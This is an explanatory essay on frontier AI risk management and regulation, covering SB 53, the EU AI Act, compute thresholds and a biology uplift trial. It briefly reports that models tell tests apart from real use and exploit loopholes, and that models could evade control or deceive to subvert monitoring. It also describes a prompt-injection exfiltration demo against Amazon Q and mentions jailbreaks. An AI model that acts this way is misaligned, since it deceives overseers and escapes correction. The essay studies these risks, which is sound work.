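# Frontier AI risk management and how it differs from AI security engineering

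## What is frontier AI risk management, and which terms does it need?

Frontier AI risk management is the practice of deciding whether to train, use or release the most capable general-purpose AI systems, given the severe harm they could cause. It also covers who may use them and with what limits and safeguards. AI security engineering is an older and narrower practice that protects an AI system, its data and its users from attackers who might break or misuse the system. "General-purpose" means that the system can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. "Frontier" roughly means the most capable at a given time, although lawmakers and scholars draw the line in different places.

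A pharmacy that stocks morphine has both problems. It needs locks, alarms and keys to keep thieves out of the cupboard. It also has to decide whether to stock morphine at all, who may buy it and in what dose, and it would still face those decisions if the lock were perfect.

Risk management can lead a developer to withhold a model or stop developing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, tabulates the policies of twelve developers as of the start of 2026. Meta's policy was to withhold any model that it rated high risk and to stop developing any that it rated critical. OpenAI's was to halt work on a model in its critical tier until safeguards and security controls met the standard for that tier. Most decisions fall between release and refusal, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum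 and colleagues, 2026) lists delay, restriction and further safeguards among the options. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to undo, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) calls for tests of dangerous abilities before deployment, limits set in advance, and the option at all times to roll the system back or shut it down.

### Two readings of "narrow"

Security engineering can be called narrow in two senses. It can mean that security engineers work on narrow AI, which is built for one task, such as detecting card fraud. It can also mean that security covers only a small part of what can go wrong with any AI system.

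The reading about narrow AI has some historical basis. Many standard attacks in the security literature make most sense against a system with a single job. For example, an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it, or adds bad examples to the classifier's training data. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues point out that committees wrote most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived.

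That ancestry causes trouble because safety work traditionally starts from a product's purpose. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set out a procedure in *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51. Its first steps are to identify the likely users, and then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a card-fraud detector, all of this fits in a paragraph. For a model that writes software, answers chemistry questions and drafts letters, nobody can list every use and misuse, and what the model can do also depends on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

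But this reading is out of date as a description of current security work. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) already treated attacks on chatbots and large language models as ordinary security research. Their examples include jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its safeguards were meant to prevent), the extraction of a chatbot's hidden instructions, and the recovery of long passages of training text from commercial chatbots. They also describe a demonstration against Amazon's business assistant, Q, in which instructions planted in material the assistant read could make it produce a link that sent the chat history to the attacker when a user clicked it.

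So the reading about harm matters more. A security team may know general-purpose models thoroughly and still deal only with trouble that starts with an attacker. Even if nobody steals or tampers with the model and every user has a valid account, it may give confident and dangerous advice, or pursue its task by means its developer never wanted. It may also help a paying customer do something terrible because nobody thought to train it to refuse.

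Qi and colleagues found that some researchers treat security problems as part of AI safety, while some security specialists treat safety as a branch of security. This disagreement can lead to laws that omit protections their supporters expected. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming without saying so that these cover protection against attackers, while officials who habitually distinguish safety from security write rules that leave it out. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both ideas.

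The glossary by Bengio and colleagues gives workable definitions of safety and security. An AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It is secure if it can withstand technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the underlying model's code. A system can therefore be secure but still unsafe. It is harder for a very capable model to be safe without being secure, because an attacker who gets through may use its abilities to harm the public.

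### The basic vocabulary

A **model** is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, labels or text. For example, an email spam filter takes in a message and labels it as spam or not spam. An AI **system** is the model together with whatever surrounds it in use, such as a chat window or a filter on its answers.

Nearly all current models learn from data, through a process called **training**, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To train the spam filter, a developer feeds it thousands of messages that people have sorted into junk and genuine mail, and the training software adjusts the filter's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes. Those numbers are the **model weights**. Anyone who copies the file that holds them, along with the fairly ordinary software needed to run it, has the filter. A junk mailer with a copy could repeatedly test messages against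 it, or alter it. Because no programmer wrote the weights, a developer can learn little about what a large model can do by reading them, and has to test the model instead.

The remaining terms come from safety and security work at large, and the pharmacy can supply the examples.

A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. The morphine is a hazard, and would be even if there were no thieves. A **threat** is a person or group that might do harm on purpose, such as the thief. A **vulnerability** is a weakness that a threat could exploit, such as a cupboard lock that opens with a bank card. Qi and colleagues associate hazards and faults with the safety tradition, and threats and attacks with the security tradition.

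A **safeguard** is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. A better lock makes theft less likely, while a supply of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, makes an overdose less severe. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline known as ISO 31000, notes that controls may not have the effect people intend or assume. For example, a rule that two pharmacists must sign for each bottle does little if the second always signs without looking.

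**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Even if a pharmacy has good locks and two honest signatures, a tired pharmacist may still misread a prescription. ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some residual risk, so they define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" rather than as zero risk.

Developers of frontier models often quote another quantity, *marginal risk*, which is the risk that one model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk can be low even when total risk is high. If three shops on a street already sell morphine with few checks, a fourth adds little marginal risk, but the street may still have far too much of the drug. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this pattern in AI, where each developer compares its new model with rivals' latest models and the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

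### Two definitions of risk

"Risk" itself has two official meanings. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect, in this usage, is any deviation from what one expected, and it can be good, bad or both. The guideline is for organisations of every kind that must manage the risks they face, so the objectives in question are the organisation's own. For a pharmacy chain that opens a new branch, a burglary belongs under risk, and so does a year of unexpectedly high sales. (ISO has marked the 2018 edition for revision, so the wording may change.)

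ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk more narrowly, as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Ziosi and colleagues paraphrase this as harm to people, which frontier work emphasizes, but the official definition would also cover a cyberattack that wrecks a power station's equipment and injures no one.

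ISO/IEC also divide the probability into three elements: how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. In the pharmacy, these are the number of patients on morphine, the rate of dispensing errors, and the chance that a nurse notices in time. The division is useful because different safeguards act on different elements. For an AI model, restricting who gets an account lowers exposure, training the model to refuse certain requests makes a hazardous event less likely, and monitoring can limit the damage if one occurs.

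Safety-critical industries often multiply severity by likelihood, but the word "combination" also allows for other ways of weighing them. A technology with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as one that kills exactly ten people every year. Multiplying gives both the same risk, though a society might tolerate one and refuse the other. This difference matters for frontier AI because a good deal of its risk comes from rare but enormous accidents.

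Frontier work relies on the Guide 51 definition mainly because of whose losses count as risks. Under ISO 31000, losing a market lead because of a delayed launch is a risk to the developer's objectives, and it can be listed in the same register as a risk of mass casualties. Guide 51 does not treat the lost lead as a risk. Avoiding that loss may still be a good reason to release the model, but then someone has to argue openly that the benefit is worth the danger to other people.

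The choice also changes what counts as dealing with a risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that the ISO 31000 approach lets an organisation transfer or accept a risk, but they exclude both options from their own account because neither reduces harm. Insurance, for example, protects the pharmacy's owner from financial loss but doesn't make the patient any safer.

None of this is specific to AI. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), a general glossary since replaced, referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. Similarly, in its work on dangerous goods, the European Union's railway agency (ERA) has a glossary entry, *Risk*, that combines the frequency of harm with its severity.

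Guide 51 has limitations. Its definition of harm does not obviously cover injuries to rights, such as discrimination or unlawful surveillance, that leave health, property and the environment untouched. It also requires a probability, and nobody has a good estimate for harms that have never happened. It does not fully replace ISO 31000, since Ziosi and colleagues still follow that guideline for the order of the work, from planning through to mitigation.

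Risk tolerance, the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept, is a harder problem. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society". For frontier models, the developer usually decides what society would accept, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking such decisions before a release. The definition is sound, but it comes from fields where an outside authority often sets the limit.

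### Three routes to severe harm

A frontier model can lead to severe harm through malicious use, through accident or misalignment, or through theft or leakage of the model itself. Others group the risks differently. The World Internet Conference uses five groups, based largely on where the harm occurs: crime, the reliability of information, critical systems, society and how people think, and catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues use malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which covers effects such as lost jobs and a gradual loss of human autonomy. These systemic effects may prove very large, but the three routes exclude them because they build up across a whole economy and one developer's decision about one model has limited influence on them.

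*Malicious use* means using a model to cause harm on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. They also cite security analyses in which companies report that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence therefore includes actual cases of misuse for cyberattacks, but only inconclusive tests for biological weapons.

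*Accident or misalignment* does not require anyone to intend harm. An accident may be a plain error, such as a wrong answer that somebody relies on. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is an environment free of messes and which disables its own vision so that it won't find any. This is a nuisance in a household robot, but misalignment is more worrying in systems that can do more before anyone notices. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

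*Theft or leakage* means that the weights leave the developer's control, whether an intruder copies them or an employee publishes them by mistake. Deliberately publishing the weights has much the same technical result, but it is a release decision, and the developer can assess the risk first. Bengio and colleagues mention theft under "risk factors" rather than in its own category, because poor cybersecurity makes it easier for malicious actors to obtain and misuse a system. This classification is reasonable, since stolen weights do no harm until someone runs them.

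Theft still merits separate treatment because it bypasses safeguards. Account checks, filters on questions and answers, monitoring and the power to withdraw a model work only while users reach the model through the developer's own computers, so they do not constrain a thief who has the weights. Safety training stays in the stolen weights, but researchers have shown that fairly simple modifications to a model can defeat it. If the developer judged the residual risk of a release tolerable with all these safeguards in place, that judgement no longer holds after a theft.

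## Which AI systems count as frontier, and what does the law ask of their developers?

The phrase "frontier AI" originally meant cutting-edge research and did not imply danger. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched news and academic databases and found the first uses around 2018, several of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for example, China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for frontier AI problems.

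That changed in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used the term for "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from very broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models are the main example. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and described frontier models simply as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones.

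Nerlich also traces the phrase's use by the British government, which announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. By September, the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and adopted a definition very close to that of Anderljung and colleagues. In November, the government held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI. Its discussion paper for the summit described frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, leaving danger out of the definition.

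California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, not by its danger or its rank among other models.

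### Relative capability, possible danger and training compute

So people who say "frontier AI" may mean any of three things, and they often don't say which. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes a similar problem with related terms, including "foundation model" and "generative AI", which writers often use interchangeably.

A definition by relative capability compares a model with its rivals. One that Anderljung and colleagues quote from earlier work covers models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" that also differ from the others in scale, design or mix of abilities. Such a definition keeps up with progress without being amended. However, a model drops out of the category once its rivals overtake it, although its own abilities haven't changed. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen this year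 will still be able to do so in two years, when it may be mediocre by comparison.

The World Internet Conference also defines frontier AI by capability and expressly sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute. Its unusually wide definition includes models that lead in a single specialized domain, as well as robots and teams of AI agents built on frontier models. Whether a system counts as frontier can change with the tools and permissions it has.

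A definition based on possible danger is closer to what people are worried about. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately use the word "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They still exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery system that researchers redirected to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues argue that whoever builds such a tool intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so more targeted laws suit it better. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may have a dangerous ability that its developer did not expect.

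That surprise also makes the danger definition hard to put into law. A company needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that nobody has a rigorous way to predict which planned models will turn out dangerous. They consider letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but worry that the list could be too rigid for a fast-moving field, or could grow until it overburdened developers. They also consider regulating only models that exceed the best model already shown to be safe. But a new model trained with less compute than the safe one may still be more capable, because of a better algorithm or better data.

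A definition based on training compute avoids these problems by ignoring capability. Suppose one developer finds an algorithm that lets it match the world's best models with a fifth of their compute, while another spends heavily on a training run that produces a weak model. The relative definition would cover only the first developer's model, and the danger definition probably would too. A compute threshold might cover only the second developer's.

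### How to count training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token during training. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

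Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is close to what Meta published for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute, and this model used more than three times that. California's threshold is 10^26, and the model reaches only 36% of it. To cross it, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

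For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the rule counts only the active weights. Training a model that has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion per token on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

California also counts computation used after the first training run. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the total includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A model first trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the 10^26 threshold after another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

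SB 53 may leave a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that one developer could publish the weights of a model just under a threshold, and another could then train it past that threshold. SB 53 would count both companies' computing power toward the model's total. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and on the most natural reading neither company qualifies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal rules for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude below a threshold, but SB 53 has no such rules.

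### Why lawmakers use a measure that everyone knows is poor

More compute has generally produced more capable models, but as algorithms improve, developers get more capability out of the same number of operations. Models that fall below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the threshold could fall over time by a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

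Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the World Internet Conference attributes significantly better results on complex problems to this extra computation and to later stages of training. The same model can do much more with an hour to work on a problem than with a second, but its training compute is the same either way.

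A model can be more capable than one trained with more compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. According to Epoch, OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller base model. If this outside estimate is right, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

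Lawmakers still use compute because the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Developers plan their compute in advance, for technical and financial reasons, so they know before training starts whether they will exceed the threshold. Compute is also a single number, and large amounts are expensive. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of 10^26 operations at nearly $100 million or more at 2023 prices, so a company that can afford the training run can usually afford to comply with the rules. University laboratories and small firms can see at once that the rules don't apply to them. Capability tests have none of these advantages, since they need a finished or half-finished model and expert judgement about the results.

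The threshold is reasonable if it is used only to decide which developers must look for danger, because training a model with more than 10^26 operations does not necessarily make it dangerous, and a model trained with fewer may not be safe. California's legislature seems to have understood this, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether it qualifies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

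### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two classes of company. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

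Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines in unusual detail. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
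- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes many harms. If a criminal gang closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack appears to fall outside the definition because humans are supervising the model. A million small frauds would not count either, because they are not a single incident. Drops in share prices also do not count, however large.

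SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form, which is a kind of marginal-risk test. The public source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

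Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report mainly contains a contact point, the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

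Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under this heading until someone was hurt. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed certain categories of incident, including this one, to those that actually result in harm. However, developers must report a model that deceives them in order to subvert monitoring even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially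 increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and those that don't can face a penalty. It gives no official the power to block a release and sets no limit on acceptable risk. Holding developers to their own rules is a sensible way to regulate a technology that legislators don't understand in detail, but a company that promises little has few commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

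The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that just meets the revenue test, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Employees responsible for dealing with these risks can sue themselves if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

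Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these requirements work, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymized summaries until January 2027.

### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" instead of "frontier" models. It defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and is much wider than California's, since a model that led to discrimination across a continent might meet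 it.

Under the EU AI Act, a model falls into the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once the model's training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of such models to test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's penalty.

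Because these duties are so general, the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, decide before releasing a model whether its risks are acceptable, and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

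New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers. Penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

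### Whether federal law will override the states

Developers that operate nationally would rather follow one set of rules, and the Trump administration has tried to give them that by removing the states' rules. Congress hasn't yet agreed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed Executive Order 14365, in which he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws.

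The task force began work in January 2026. But the Commerce Department's review, which was supposed to identify onerous state laws, had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

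A federal statute could override SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft borrowed heavily from California's law, with the same $500 million revenue test and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It was stricter in some respects, since licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months and penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

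The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, covers developers above 10^26 operations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office said the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But by November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan had published a summary of a rewritten bill that would set only a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text.

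The November elections make a sweeping federal override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but that the new majority's AI policy is still unclear. Any bill the old Congress leaves unfinished lapses in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had displaced SB 53, and large developers had good reason to prepare for New York's rules as well.

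### Compliance documents and company policies

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required one. Now that the law requires one, OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents, one for regulators and one for their own use.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document that accompanies its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new one is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. It covers the code's four risks but defines capability levels for only three. OpenAI calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, "exploratory".

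Anthropic made the same division in December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks good practice should be.

There are decent reasons to keep a company's safety policy separate from its legal obligations. OpenAI points out that its policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to models the law does not cover. A company might also hesitate to try ambitious safety commitments if each one exposed it to a lawsuit.

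But keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance document also affects what anyone can enforce. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the act. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company can probably weaken it without breaking the framework or having to publish its reasons within 30 days. It would still be liable for materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The compliance document is therefore the first place to look for what a developer has bound itself to do.

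Small differences in wording can matter. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model's contribution to more than 50 fatalities, whereas SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together. A nerve-gas attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The statute's definition is the legally binding one, and the discrepancy is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI introduces its figure with "including" and says elsewhere that it uses the statute's definition.

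### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics think the term "frontier" does harm. In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) calls on readers to reject it outright. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to the metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). Americans used the idea of an open frontier to justify taking land from the people who already lived there, and Schneier and Sanders fear that AI companies will use it the same way. They compare companies that train on copyrighted material to the gold miners of the 1840s, who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to keep what they claimed.

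The British sociologist Jack Stilgoe, whom Nerlich quotes, complained that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda for the 2023 summit, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Others pointed to existing harms, such as those from inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and hiring.

The objection to the metaphor seems to me the weaker of the two, because the word has also served as a warning. Nerlich compares "frontier" to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest either pioneering innovation or danger ahead. Schneier and Sanders feared that the label would help companies escape regulation, but California uses it to identify the companies it regulates.

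Stilgoe's complaint has more force. Evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks since he made it makes it hard to call all of the risks imaginary, but the choice of which risks to focus on does shape the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, doesn't cover a biased hiring system. Anderljung and colleagues answer that frontier regulation should be only one part of a wider policy and that governments should also deal urgently with the harms of existing systems, which is a fair answer if governments do both.

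People can call almost any new model "frontier" to sound important, and a dangerous model can lose the label simply by getting old. A numerical threshold prevents the first problem but not the second, because as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can have dangerous abilities. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then need to pass another law.

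## Which capabilities set frontier systems apart?

A compute threshold determines which developers must look for dangerous abilities, but those developers still have to decide which abilities to look for. Most concern centres on four: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, working for long stretches without supervision, and doing AI research. A single general-purpose model can have all four, along with thousands of harmless abilities that draw on the same knowledge.

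### How generality complicates testing

Frontier AI has no single defined use and little history from which to estimate failure rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts this in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) with a nuclear plant, which has one purpose and long records that let engineers estimate how often a pump will fail. AI developers' risk estimates are therefore mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from expert opinion.

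Developers can't simply remove dangerous abilities, because useful work often depends on them. The forum's example is biology, where the skills that speed up drug discovery could also make a bioweapon easier to build.

Models also gain some abilities that their developers didn't plan. Training a model to write better software will probably make it better at finding flaws in other people's software, since both depend on understanding code. The developer may not think to test for the second ability.

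A model's abilities can grow after release, whereas a drug stays the same after a regulator approves it. This can happen when someone trains the model further, connects it to new tools or lets it work for longer on each problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the limit on how much computation AI agents could use during a test changed their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

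A test on release day is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of a system's capabilities than a maximum. The evidence is also much better for some harms than for others.

### Biology and chemistry

The fear about biology is that a model could make up for the training a would-be attacker lacks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a world in which genetic recipes are widely available and basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars. Skill remains a barrier, especially in working out why a delicate experiment has failed. If a model could supply that skill, many more people might be able to make a dangerous pathogen.

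Test results suggest that models can troubleshoot problems in virology. The non-profit SecureBio has a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

It is harder to determine how much this ability helps someone doing laboratory work. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with working without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in the largest randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

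In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half had the internet with AI tools blocked. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody gave the participants a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

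The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure. Forecasters had expected 27% with the models and 12% without.

With so few successes in either group, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

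The AI group did slightly better on partial results. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

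Better answers didn't produce more virus, partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices were unlikely to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

The trial doesn't show what would happen with later models. It began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and by December 2026 developers had released several newer generations. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because specialised biology tools have since reduced some of the errors that held people back, and users may get better at asking for help. They had turned off the models' safety filters, so the filters don't explain the poor results.

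The trial also did not cover trained biologists. One of the people who ran it, writing for the AI-testing research non-profit METR (2026), points out that it addressed a single threat model, meaning one account of who might cause harm and how. Assessing a team of experts working on a new kind of weapon would require a different and much harder study. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The author wants more trials, perhaps two a year, and argues that the $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run them.

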